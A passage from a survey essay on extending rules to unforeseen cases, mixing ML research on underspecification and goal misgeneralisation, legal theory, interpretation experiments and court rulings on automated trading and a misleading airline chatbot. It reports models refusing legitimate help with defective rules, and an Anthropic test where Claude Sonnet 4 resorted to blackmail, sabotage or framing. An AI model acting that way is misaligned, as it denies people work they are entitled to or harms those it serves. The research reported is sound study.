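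D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on new cases from the same source as the training data. If builders select only for performance on such cases, which of these predictors they get is arbitrary. The researchers retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, changing only details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The retrained versions did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which check how a system handles particular kinds of input.

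D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the system's intended use. In one such conflict, a skin-cancer program relied heavily on ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink predicted the label in the training images, so the most accurate program for those images would have to use it. When a problem is underspecified, a program that does what its builders want may fit the data as well as any other, but the builders may not get that one. The researchers attribute underspecification to a lack of positivity, which here means that the training data contain too few of the cases that would separate one rule from another. The park keeper's records, for instance, contain nothing that has a motor and is quiet.

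Two purchasing agents trained in the same way could therefore agree with the board on every old file and still disagree with each other about the wallet payment. The retailer might discover this by training several versions and comparing their answers to invented cases, but not by testing them on more old files. Even then, a disagreement wouldn't show which answer was right.

### The agent that ran past the coin

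Underspecification can also affect what an agent pursues. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described what became a standard example, from the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent tended to run past it to the end. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the researchers had specified the goal correctly, because the agent got its reward if and only if it collected the coin. But going to the end of the level had earned the same reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

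Later work has tried to measure and predict which goal an agent will learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods meant to prevent the problem, and checks that agents which fail are pursuing a substitute goal and aren't just incompetent. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests, and in the test levels it can reach at most three chests. A mouse that carries more than three keys has probably learned to value keys too highly. A purchasing agent might likewise learn to value computing time for its own sake if more computing time had always helped the firm during training.

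In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, and trained some of them again with a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Training had not taught the agents to choose between the objects in these pairs, but their choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the choices predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents tended to follow shape more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

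Brown and Young could also predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history alone. The mazes were deliberately simple, so this may not carry over to a purchasing agent. If it does, the retailer could predict how its agent would treat the wallet payment, but would still have to determine how the agent should treat it.

### When a ruling creates the label

The reward rule in CoinRun covers a coin in any position, so nobody doubts what the agent should have done, and researchers can move the coin and count the failures. The definitions of covariate and concept shift similarly assume that *p*(*y* | *x*) is something the program can get wrong. If Hart is right about the toy car, 64 rules remain because nobody has chosen between them, and there is no true rule for a better program to find. Dworkin could accept the machine-learning account, since he thinks a right answer usually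 exists before a ruling.

The account also has trouble with the effect of a ruling on later cases. In most classification tasks, one label has no effect on the others. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog whatever label the next photograph gets. In law, as Caputo points out, each decision becomes a precedent for later ones. If the park keeper admits the toy car, that eliminates 32 of the 64 rules, including the motor rule, but leaves the noise-and-danger rule and the adult rule. Those two give different results for an electric wheelchair, which is quiet and carries an adult. If the keeper bans the toy car instead, the motor rule is the only one of the three simple rules left, and it bans the wheelchair.

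A decision about a toy therefore changes the case for admitting a wheelchair. A computer scientist could call this a concept shift, but here the act of classifying causes the change, whereas usually the world changes independently of the program. If the keeper simply followed the program, the program's arbitrary choice among the 64 rules would become a precedent.

The way builders handle missing labels can greatly change a model's predictions. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) trained models to classify whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a fair trial. They counted only rulings of the court's highest body, the 17-judge Grand Chamber, as ground truth. Smaller Chambers of seven judges decide most cases, and nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have ruled on those. They compared nine ways of handling these cases, such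 as keeping the Chamber's verdict, copying the verdict in the most similar Grand Chamber case, or recording a violation if even one judge had voted for it. Depending on the method, the average prediction for one fairly ordinary case ranged from 0.02 to 0.93, where 1 means a violation.

The researchers tested weak models on only 34 Grand Chamber cases, so some of that spread may be noise. But *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) reports a similar pattern in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. Models that did about equally well on patients with known outcomes could differ drastically in their predictions for patients whose outcomes nobody can know. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), how the researchers treated unknown labels mattered at least as much as which model they used.

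Steging and Zbiegień distinguish this problem from the philosophical dispute about whether the law determines an answer, because the Grand Chamber might well have given a clear answer in the cases that never reached it.

### A purpose as a preference among rules

Fuller would say that the park keeper should ask what the ban is for. If it is meant to keep the park quiet and safe, the noise-and-danger rule is the natural choice and the toy car may come in. In machine-learning terms, the purpose acts as an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data. Every system that learns from examples needs one. Brown and Young's agents, for example, preferred shape to colour although both had predicted the reward equally well. A purpose differs from other inductive biases in that people can state it and argue about it.

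But the keeper's records can't justify the purpose, because they fit the other rules just as well. The town might have banned motors as the simplest way to keep out exhaust fumes. To choose between these purposes, the keeper needs something beyond the labels, such as the council's minutes or a view about what parks are for. Kripke's sceptic could then ask why those support one rule over another.

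Engineers face a practical version of the same difficulty. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), choosing a training method or network design to suit a particular dataset still relies largely on trial and error. That works if engineers have labelled cases to compare results on, but there are no labelled cases of a payment to a software buyer.

Giving a model reasons seems to affect how it generalises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with invented situations in which an AI model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI had behaved properly reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training examples also tended to discuss the ethics and values behind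 the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma, worked about as well, even though the model itself had no decision to make in them.

The developer ran these tests on its own model, and the responses that gave reasons may have been better in other ways too. The tests also involve questions with widely agreed answers, since hardly anyone thinks the model should blackmail an engineer. The results suggest that reasons help a model reach an agreed answer in an unfamiliar setting. They don't show that reasons would lead it to the right answer about the wallet payment, where loyalty conflicts with preventing private enrichment.

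*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that developers should store values together with their justifications, so that a system can apply them in situations nobody foresaw. In its example, an AI told to "be helpful" is asked by a student for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could give the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts without answering, and any of these could count as "helpful". If the developers had recorded that help should leave students better able to do their own work, the AI would have a reason not to give the answers. The retailer could similarly record that the gifts rule exists to keep all of the firm's money where the firm can audit it. That might settle the wallet payment, but only because the firm would have chosen among the rule's possible purposes.

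### Noticing that a case is new

An agent that can't classify an unfamiliar case could still refer it to the board if it detected that the case was unfamiliar. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs start from a classifier trained on known categories. They flag an input if the classifier gives no label a high probability, or if its internal representation of the input is far from those of the training examples.

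Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach tests whether an input is new. A program trained only to tell cars from trucks may not learn what makes a dog different from both, and may label a dog a truck with high confidence. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal representations to detect pictures of dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the classifier represented dogs much as it represented cats. They conclude that larger models and more data don't remove the basic problem.

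A classifier can also be unsure about a familiar kind of case. If the board had sometimes allowed £20 lunches and sometimes forbidden them, a detector based on uncertainty would refer every £20 lunch to the board. The same detector might let the wallet payment through because that payment closely resembles the banked rebate.

Large language models learn from so much text that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has become blurry, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026). *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem in its first experiments by training a small model from scratch on simple stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adding some. A purchasing agent built on a large model has probably learned from text about kickbacks, crypto wallets and AI agents, so it might not detect anything unusual in the supplier's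 offer, even though no authority has ruled on one like it. The agent would need to detect a gap in the board's rulings, which is different from a gap in its own training text.

Evidence is mixed on whether models recognise legally doubtful cases. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested how well nine models find legal provisions that French judgments apply without citing. Seven produced significantly more false positives on cases where legal experts disagreed, yet the models were no less confident about those cases. For a combination of models trained on labelled examples, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.30 on disputed cases and 0.15 on the rest.

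*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found more hesitation when it asked models about the legal philosophy in court opinions and dissents. The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. The models could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say", which may partly explain the difference. A purchasing agent that could only take or refuse a payment would not have that option.

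*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested something close to Hart's distinction between the settled core and the open fringe. Four models classified conditions as either mechanically checkable by a program or requiring judgement. Agreement was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear examples, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from regulatory text. The models also made different errors with different kinds of rule. GPT-4o, an older model, was the least likely of the four to classify conditions in statutes as mechanical, but the most likely to do so for rules written for AI agents. Those rules often name a data field, such as "customer_consent_logged", which makes the condition look mechanical. A purchasing agent with this weakness might read "personal benefit: none" on a supplier's form and conclude that it had nothing to ask the board.

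## How people and language models extend rules in experiments

Fuller thought that people always consult a rule's purpose when they apply it, and Schauer doubted it. Their disagreement is partly about what people do, so it can be tested. Researchers describe an act that violates a rule's wording but not its purpose, or the reverse, and ask people whether it breaks the rule. The answers also show how far people agree, which matters for an agent trying to predict a community's verdict. Researchers have now given language models related tests, although some of these measure a different skill.

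### No dogs in the restaurant

A group of experimental philosophers turned Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs into a survey. They told 272 volunteers, most without legal training, that after a dog ran around barking, the restaurant's owner banned dogs to stop behaviour that bothered other customers. Each volunteer read four of eight stories and said whether the customer in each had broken the rule. One customer carried a dog so still that it looked like a teddy bear. Others brought a stuffed dog, a guide dog, a goldfish, or a badly behaved dog in a realistic pig costume.

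Of the volunteers who judged an ordinary badly behaved dog, 97% said its owner had broken the rule, and 96% said the same when the dog was dressed as a pig. The figure was 48% for the guide dog and 7% for the goldfish.

The volunteers also rated, from 1 to 7, how clearly the thing was a dog and how clearly it bothered other customers. The odds of a "yes" verdict were 1.57 times as high for each extra point on the dog rating and 1.30 times as high for each extra point on the bother rating. Between the bottom and top of the scale, the odds therefore differed by a factor of about 15 for the dog rating and about 5 for the bother rating. This suggests that both the rule's wording and its purpose counted toward the verdict, and that wording counted more.

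This survey covered a single rule, and its volunteers were mostly young people recruited through social media. In later experiments, the researchers used more rules and varied whether an act broke a rule's wording and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. In their example, a host bans shoes to keep his home clean, and a friend walks in barefoot with muddy feet, which obeys the wording but defeats the purpose. Across these experiments, whether an act broke the wording affected people's verdicts more than whether it defeated the purpose.

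These results suggest that anyone predicting a stranger's verdict should usually start with the wording. But the wording can help very little, as it does with the guide dog. Two volunteers picked at random would disagree roughly 6% of the time about the badly behaved dog, but half the time about the guide dog. If panels of five people like these voted without discussion, about 46% of the panels would find that the guide dog broke the rule. Even a forecaster who knew the exact split could predict a verdict on the guide dog hardly better than by tossing a coin.

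The volunteers agreed that a guide dog is a dog, and the owner had stated the rule's purpose. They disagreed only about how much that purpose should matter when the wording was clear. People at the retailer would also have to decide what "personal benefit" means and which of several purposes the gifts rule has, so they would probably agree even less about the wallet payment.

### Blame, sympathy and time to think

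People's verdicts also depend on what they think of the person they are judging. In the same series of experiments, people who answered spontaneously relied more on whether the person deserved blame, but this effect disappeared in conditions that made them analyse the case. In six further studies with 2,541 participants, run by a team that included some of the same researchers, moral opinions about the rule or the character of the person who broke it led people away from the literal reading. This tendency was stronger under time pressure and weaker when people had a chance to reflect.

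Katz, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University, tested whether a method of legal interpretation can reduce the influence of sympathy for a litigant, in two studies involving 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Participants tended to favour litigants they sympathised with, but did so less when told to apply the plain meaning of the law than when told to consider the legislature's intention or the policy behind it.

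This somewhat supports Schauer's worry that a rule restrains people less when its purpose can override its wording. An interpreter who asks what the legislature would have wanted can more easily reach the result that helps the person she likes. The literal verdict isn't necessarily better, though, since sympathy sometimes reflects something that matters, as it may with the owner of a guide dog.

An agent that wants to predict the ethics board's decision should therefore be careful about whom it asks and how. A quick poll of the retailer's employees would collect spontaneous reactions, whereas the board will discuss the payment for an hour with the rule in front of it. The old files may also be a poor guide to how people will feel about the buyer. A human buyer who put a supplier's money towards his team's work might get some sympathy. It is hard to say whether software would get more or less,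 since all the customers in the restaurant stories were human.

### The wording as a meeting point

In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) also found that people across 15 countries generally relied on the letter of a rule more than its spirit when deciding which acts broke it. The strength of this preference varied markedly, because moral judgements influenced people's verdicts more in some countries than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral judgements aside.

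The researchers, whose studies had 5,794 participants in total, then tested an explanation for the preference. They had pairs of people play a game in which the players gained by coordinating their verdicts but could not communicate. This made the players stick more closely to the rule's literal meaning. Hannikainen and colleagues think the literal meaning serves as a focal point, an answer that each player expects the other to choose. Both players can read the rule's text, but they can't easily guess each other's view of its purpose when their moral opinions about the rule differ.

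Like Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers, the players in this game gain by reaching the same verdict. The game also suggests that predicting other people's verdicts can affect how much weight people give a rule's purpose. If people read rules more literally when they try to match each other, a community whose members all predict one another may drift towards following the wording, even if most of them would privately prefer to follow the purpose.

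That helps with the guide dog, because "dog" has an obvious literal meaning that players can agree on. But "personal" in "personal benefit" can be read in two ways, and it isn't obvious which one a stranger would pick. Two employees who gained by agreeing about the wallet payment might instead settle on the simple idea that a buyer shouldn't take money from a supplier, or on the view that software can't be an "employee". The experiment gives no reason to expect one over the other.

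The variation between countries matters to a firm with offices in several of them, because a predictor trained on verdicts from one country could wrongly predict how people in another would apply the same rule. Similarly, a predictor trained on the views of shop staff would probably overestimate how much moral opinions would matter to a board of lawyers.

### Finding the purpose and the doubtful words

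The restaurant's owner gave his reason, but many rules come without one. In *Purposes in law and in life*, de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues asked how people decide what such a rule is for. Across four studies, they found evidence that people use the same criteria for rules as for physical objects. This suggests that people don't have a special way of thinking about rules that only lawyers could learn, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to predict such judgements. Still, people can disagree about what an object is for. Someone might say that an old church that now houses a bookshop is for worship, because it was built for that, or for selling books, because that is its use now. Employees could disagree in much the same way about the purpose of the retailer's gifts rule if the retailer wrote it to stop free holidays but now relies on it mainly to keep money where auditors can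 see it.

People also disagree about which words in a rule are open-textured. In one experiment, 20 law students at Maastricht University worked in pairs on parts of four European legal texts, including the EU's data protection regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights. Each student listed the words that seemed open-textured, a term the researchers used broadly to include vague, ambiguous and contested words. When the students worked alone, agreement within pairs averaged 0.24, where 0 is chance. It rose to 0.70 after partners exchanged lists and said which of each other's words they accepted.

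Students marked 761 different words in the first round, but both partners marked only 106 of them. An agent instructed to refer every unsettled question to its ethics board would ask constantly if it referred whatever any reader might find doubtful, but would miss some real gaps if it referred only what most readers find doubtful. The higher figure from the second round suggests that many of the differences were oversights, because students accepted doubts they hadn't noticed once somebody pointed them out. Some may have just gone along with their partners, although the researchers checked for signs of careless agreement and found none.

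### Language models as interpreters

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), an early comparison of a language model with human judges, found that the model was more legalistic. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal that other researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether precedent supported the defendant and in how sympathetic he seemed. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. Changing the instructions did not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges.

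GPT-4o is several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest. The precedent in that case also addressed the point in dispute. A model could follow an applicable precedent more faithfully than a judge does and still have no good way to decide a case that no precedent covers.

Developers often write rules for AI systems in ordinary language, and different models can read the same rule differently. Luxi He and colleagues (2025) studied this disagreement in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They took 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real conversations with chatbots and had a panel of models judge whether responses complied with such rules. They then tried two remedies borrowed from law. They rewrote ambiguous rules, as a legislature or an agency might, and they gave the models instructions for interpreting rules, similar to the canons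 of interpretation that judges use. Both remedies made the panel's verdicts significantly more consistent.

Researchers can use this approach without a correct answer, because they only have to count how often the models agree. But the models can agree on a bad verdict. Models that learned from much the same text may share a misreading, and a rewritten rule may be clearer because it settles the question in a way its authors would not have chosen. If the retailer changed "personal benefit" to "anything of value under the buyer's control", a panel of models would probably agree that the wallet payment breaks the rule.

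### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested what models do when a rule's wording plainly covers an act but there are strong reasons to break the rule. They put together 1,290 requests for help with something a rule forbids. In some, the body that made the rule has no right to make it, for instance because it has exceeded its jurisdiction. In others, the rule is absurd or obsolete, the authority applies it unfairly, or the rule is good but the user has a compelling reason for an exception. For comparison, the set includes requests to evade fair rules that an authority is applying properly.

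The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Newer models have since replaced several of these. GPT-5.4, itself one of the models tested, classified the replies without being told which model wrote them. Two human reviewers who checked 200 replies almost always agreed with it about whether a reply gave usable help. The models helped in 24.6% of the cases with a defective rule or a justified exception, compared with 4.2% of those with a fair rule. In the other 75.4%, they refused outright or offered sympathy and alternatives that didn't enable the user to do what they had asked about.

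The risk of giving out dangerous information explains part of the result, since a method for getting round a bad rule can also serve a bad purpose. Pattison and colleagues flagged more than half of the requests as potentially dangerous in this way, but the models also declined 59.6% of the rest.

The models often identified a reason against the rule and still declined, as its wording required. They discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of these cases, and in more than half of the refusals. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the model that classified the replies credited them with this kind of reasoning more readily than the human reviewers did.

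The models differed widely. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests about defective rules and justified exceptions. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of these, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 is just more permissive and doesn't discriminate better between rules. That seems a little harsh, since the gap between its two rates is 24.5 percentage points, slightly wider than the average across the models. Still, a retailer would be unlikely to want an adviser that helps staff with a third of their requests to evade fair rules.

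Among requests with a strong reason to break the rule, models helped least often (22.7%) when the rule was good but the user's case was a justified exception. The buyer who collapses at a supplier's warehouse and accepts a ride to hospital is such a case. If he later asked one of these models how to keep the ride out of the firm's gift register, it would probably reply with sympathy and suggest that he talk to the ethics board.

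For a purchasing agent, that might be good advice. A model may refuse to help someone evade a rule while still judging that his case is an exception, and leave the decision to somebody with authority. Pattison and colleagues regard refusal as a moral failure because their cases involve obvious injustice, often with nobody fair to appeal to. The retailer's board is legitimate and willing to listen, so waiting for its ruling does much less harm.

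### Finding a hidden rule

The experiments described so far give people and models a written rule. In *NormGym*, a simulated community that Li and colleagues built, a newcomer has to work the rule out first. It shares a small grid with five to nine other agents and must complete an errand, such as ordering at a café's counter and then leaving. The 50 hidden rules govern where agents may go, when and how they may move, how they must queue, and how they share things such as seats. For example, a rule might ban agents from a marked area or require customers to queue in a zigzag. Because the rules are arbitrary, a model can't succeed by recalling how people normally behave in cafés.

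After each model had learned for 200 steps, the researchers tested it in 150 new episodes on the layout where it had learned the rule and 150 on a different layout. They designed every episode so that the shortest route would break the rule. A model succeeded if it completed its errand without breaking the rule.

| | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
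| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when the researchers told it the rule, so it mostly failed because it hadn't worked out the rule, not because it couldn't follow it. The human figure shows that people can solve the puzzles, but it overstates how well a typical person does, because the table counts only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 rules, which makes about four attempts per rule.

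The models' stated beliefs about the rule improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the rule and being sanctioned. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw other agents do the opposite 173 times without being sanctioned, but kept its belief until it was sanctioned itself.

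An attentive purchasing agent could learn a lot about a firm's customs without getting into trouble, by watching its human colleagues accept discounts and turn down hampers every week. Training helped models only a little. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, its success rate on the rules held back for testing rose from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

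Claude Opus 5 lost only four percentage points on the new layouts, or six episodes out of 150. These layouts only require a model to apply a definite rule in a new place. A ban on a marked area applies to a post office exactly as it applies to a café, and the program already contains the label for every possible step. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model can extend a rule to a case that the rule leaves open, as the gifts rule leaves open a payment to software.

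### Copying the group's habits

In *Reading the Room*, the debate experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the hidden rules also have a definite answer for every case, but they concern how to write. The 48 rules include using a certain symbol and ending with a farewell. The agents discuss difficult exam questions, and a newcomer that breaks the group's rule gets only the reply "No response." The newcomer is a small model, Gemma-3 4B, so it gains a lot from hearing the others' reasoning.

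The newcomer learned almost nothing from a record of past debates alone, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. They then added a component that edits the newcomer's message to fit the group's practice before anyone sees it. The simplest version rewrites the message to resemble those of established members. Other versions first write down a guess at the rule, or compare accepted messages with rejected ones. These additions helped considerably, but the size of the improvement depended on the component's model. Messages followed the rule about 69% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, and about 35% with two smaller models.

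Success also depended on details unrelated to a rule's difficulty. One component based on the model Qwen3 8B got the newcomer to open its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time, although the rules differed only in that word. The researchers suspect that the components follow patterns that the underlying model produces easily more than they follow what the group enforces.

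This fits the copying of irrelevant quirks, which increased as rule-following improved. One component's written description of the rule required the symbol that the group enforced, but also another symbol and two words that individual members happened to use. A component that compared accepted with rejected messages copied fewer quirks but still copied some.

Li and colleagues tested for the same weakness and got a more favourable result. They took the eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight rules, but its score fell on the other two.

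Several differences could explain why the two teams disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models that Wynn and colleagues used, and Li and colleagues ran their check only on rules it had already mastered. The sanctions also carry different amounts of information. In *NormGym*, a red cross appears over an agent immediately after a forbidden step, so an observer knows which step was wrong. "No response" applies to a whole message, and anything in the message might have caused it. Sanctions in real communities probably fall somewhere between the two. A purchasing agent whose manager stopped answering its emails would have to guess whether she objected to a payment, a supplier or the wording of an email.

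### Tests without an answer key

In both of these experiments, an agent fails only by missing a rule it could have found. To test how an agent extends an open rule, researchers need cases with no agreed answer and a way to score the agent without one.

One option is to score models on how well they predict disagreement among people. The volunteers in the restaurant survey split 48 to 52 over the guide dog, so a model that predicted a near-even split would score better than one that confidently predicted a breach. Predicting disagreement would help an agent decide whether to ask before it acts, but the test would not show whether the model could give a good reason for either verdict. The study of French judgments on which legal experts disagreed suggests that models may predict disagreement poorly, since most of them were no less confident about the disputed cases.

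Researchers could also measure consistency. He and colleagues' panel of models shows how to do this across interpreters, and a researcher could also check a single agent against itself. An agent that refuses a wallet payment in one cryptocurrency but accepts the same payment in another has made a mistake, whichever verdict is right. But the researcher has to decide which details shouldn't affect the verdict. It seems safe to include the choice of currency, but people at the retailer would argue about whether it matters if the buyer is human or software.

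In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar, who also worked on *Blind Refusal*, proposes looking at how models handle reasons. He uses "normative competence" more broadly than Hadfield does, to mean the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He thinks tests of this ability shouldn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers which a model must match. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he points out that liberal democracies presuppose lasting disagreement about deep moral questions. On this approach, an agent could handle the wallet payment well whether it took the money or refused it, if it noticed what was at stake and responded sensibly.

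Lazar reports that, while preparing the study of refusals, he wanted help finding people who had asked online for advice about getting round unjust rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, flatly refused. Claude was also reluctant, but it explained its concerns and went ahead once he had answered them. This is only an anecdote about two products at one moment, but it shows that two agents can both decline at first and differ in whether they respond to further reasons. A score for the final answer would miss that difference.

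Lazar also separates the ability to recognise reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says that his group has mostly studied the first. The two should not be treated as one, since the models that refused in his own experiment often discussed what was wrong with a rule and then did nothing about it. Scoring reasons is also difficult because somebody has to judge whether an agent weighed a consideration or only mentioned it. The model that classified the replies in *Blind Refusal* was too generous in making this judgement.

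That study also shows how easily a test can leave out open cases. Pattison and colleagues wanted every refusal based on a defeated rule to be a clear mistake, so they discarded any case in which a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule. They acknowledge that they therefore didn't measure how models respond to contested cases. The same filter would have removed the wallet payment, because a reasonable person at the retailer could defend either answer.

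## How courts have first classified automated conduct

Once somebody sues, a judge has to decide, whereas Pattison and colleagues could discard any case in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. A few courts and tribunals have applied old rules to programs that traded, advised customers or shopped without a person checking each step.

### A contract between two programs

On 19 April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine completed 13 trades in which software acted for both sides. In these trades, the firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. It received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins.

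Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords but forgotten to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program had supplied most of the offers on Quoine's exchange, so the list of offers gradually emptied. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. By then the best price was 10 bitcoins per ether, compared with a usual rate of about 0.04. It came from B2C2's program, which Maxime Boonen had written to fall back on that price so that it would keep running if it had no market prices.

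Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied mainly on the law of unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a basic term and the other knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other party knew or should have known when the contract was made, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades until they were over.

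In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge. Quoine had asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the trades. The four judges called this "wholly artificial" because the traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not bargained for a right to check the results. They also quoted two commentators who warned that automated traders would escape the rule entirely if only a party's knowledge at the moment of the trade counted.

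The majority therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The majority also counted anything he learned before the trades, so that a programmer who discovered a mistake later and left the program running to profit from it could not rely on his earlier ignorance. But Boonen mainly wanted to keep his program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know of the mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". B2C2 won on the contract claim.

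The majority also reasoned that, because both sides' programs had worked as designed, the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would function, not about the price. The trial judge, who also ruled for B2C2, had thought the mistake did concern the price.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the stricter version of the rule didn't apply. But he thought the more flexible version should cover a mistake this basic, because any human trader would have recognised it at once. B2C2 did recognise it, and at 6.15 the next morning sent Quoine a message with the words "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had seen the trades as they happened. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since the mistake was easy to correct and nobody had shown that reversing them would harm a third party.

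The judges hardly disagreed about the facts, and both sides relied on the same earlier Singapore case about a mistaken price. They disagreed about how much certainty contract law should give up for fairness when no human sees a trade. Their disagreement fits Hart's account of an unsettled aim. Mance quoted Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, in support of both certainty and fairness. The majority drew on other analogies, including English cases about insurance software and about a machine that issued parking tickets.

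The ruling came 34 months after the trades. It may not help much with newer systems, because the majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that might "be said to have a mind of its own". Nobody programmed the retailer's purchasing agent to respond in any particular way to an offer of money in a crypto wallet, so its programmer's state of mind may do little to explain why it took the money.

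### A chatbot's wrong advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that the airline would accept an application for its reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after issuing a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price and then applied for the reduced fare. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained the policy correctly.

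The relevant rule was negligent misrepresentation, under which a company must take reasonable care not to mislead its customers. An Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". The remaining questions were whether the chatbot's statement counted as the airline's own and whether Moffatt should have checked it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He compared the chatbot to an ordinary web page and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, in whatever form. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check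 one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Unlike the judges in Singapore, Rivers did not need to find a person who knew or should have known about a mistake, because the rule depended only on whether the company had been careful. He also did not consider how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada had given him no information about it. The comparison with a web page would apply whether the program repeated scripted answers or composed its own.

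The ruling took 15 months. Its value as a precedent is limited, partly because the tribunal hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other private law specialists, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". Air Canada also argued its case badly. It didn't explain why it wasn't responsible for its representatives, and it relied on contract terms that it didn't supply. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. The case was new, but perhaps not very hard once Rivers had compared the chatbot to a web page.

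### Who enters the shop

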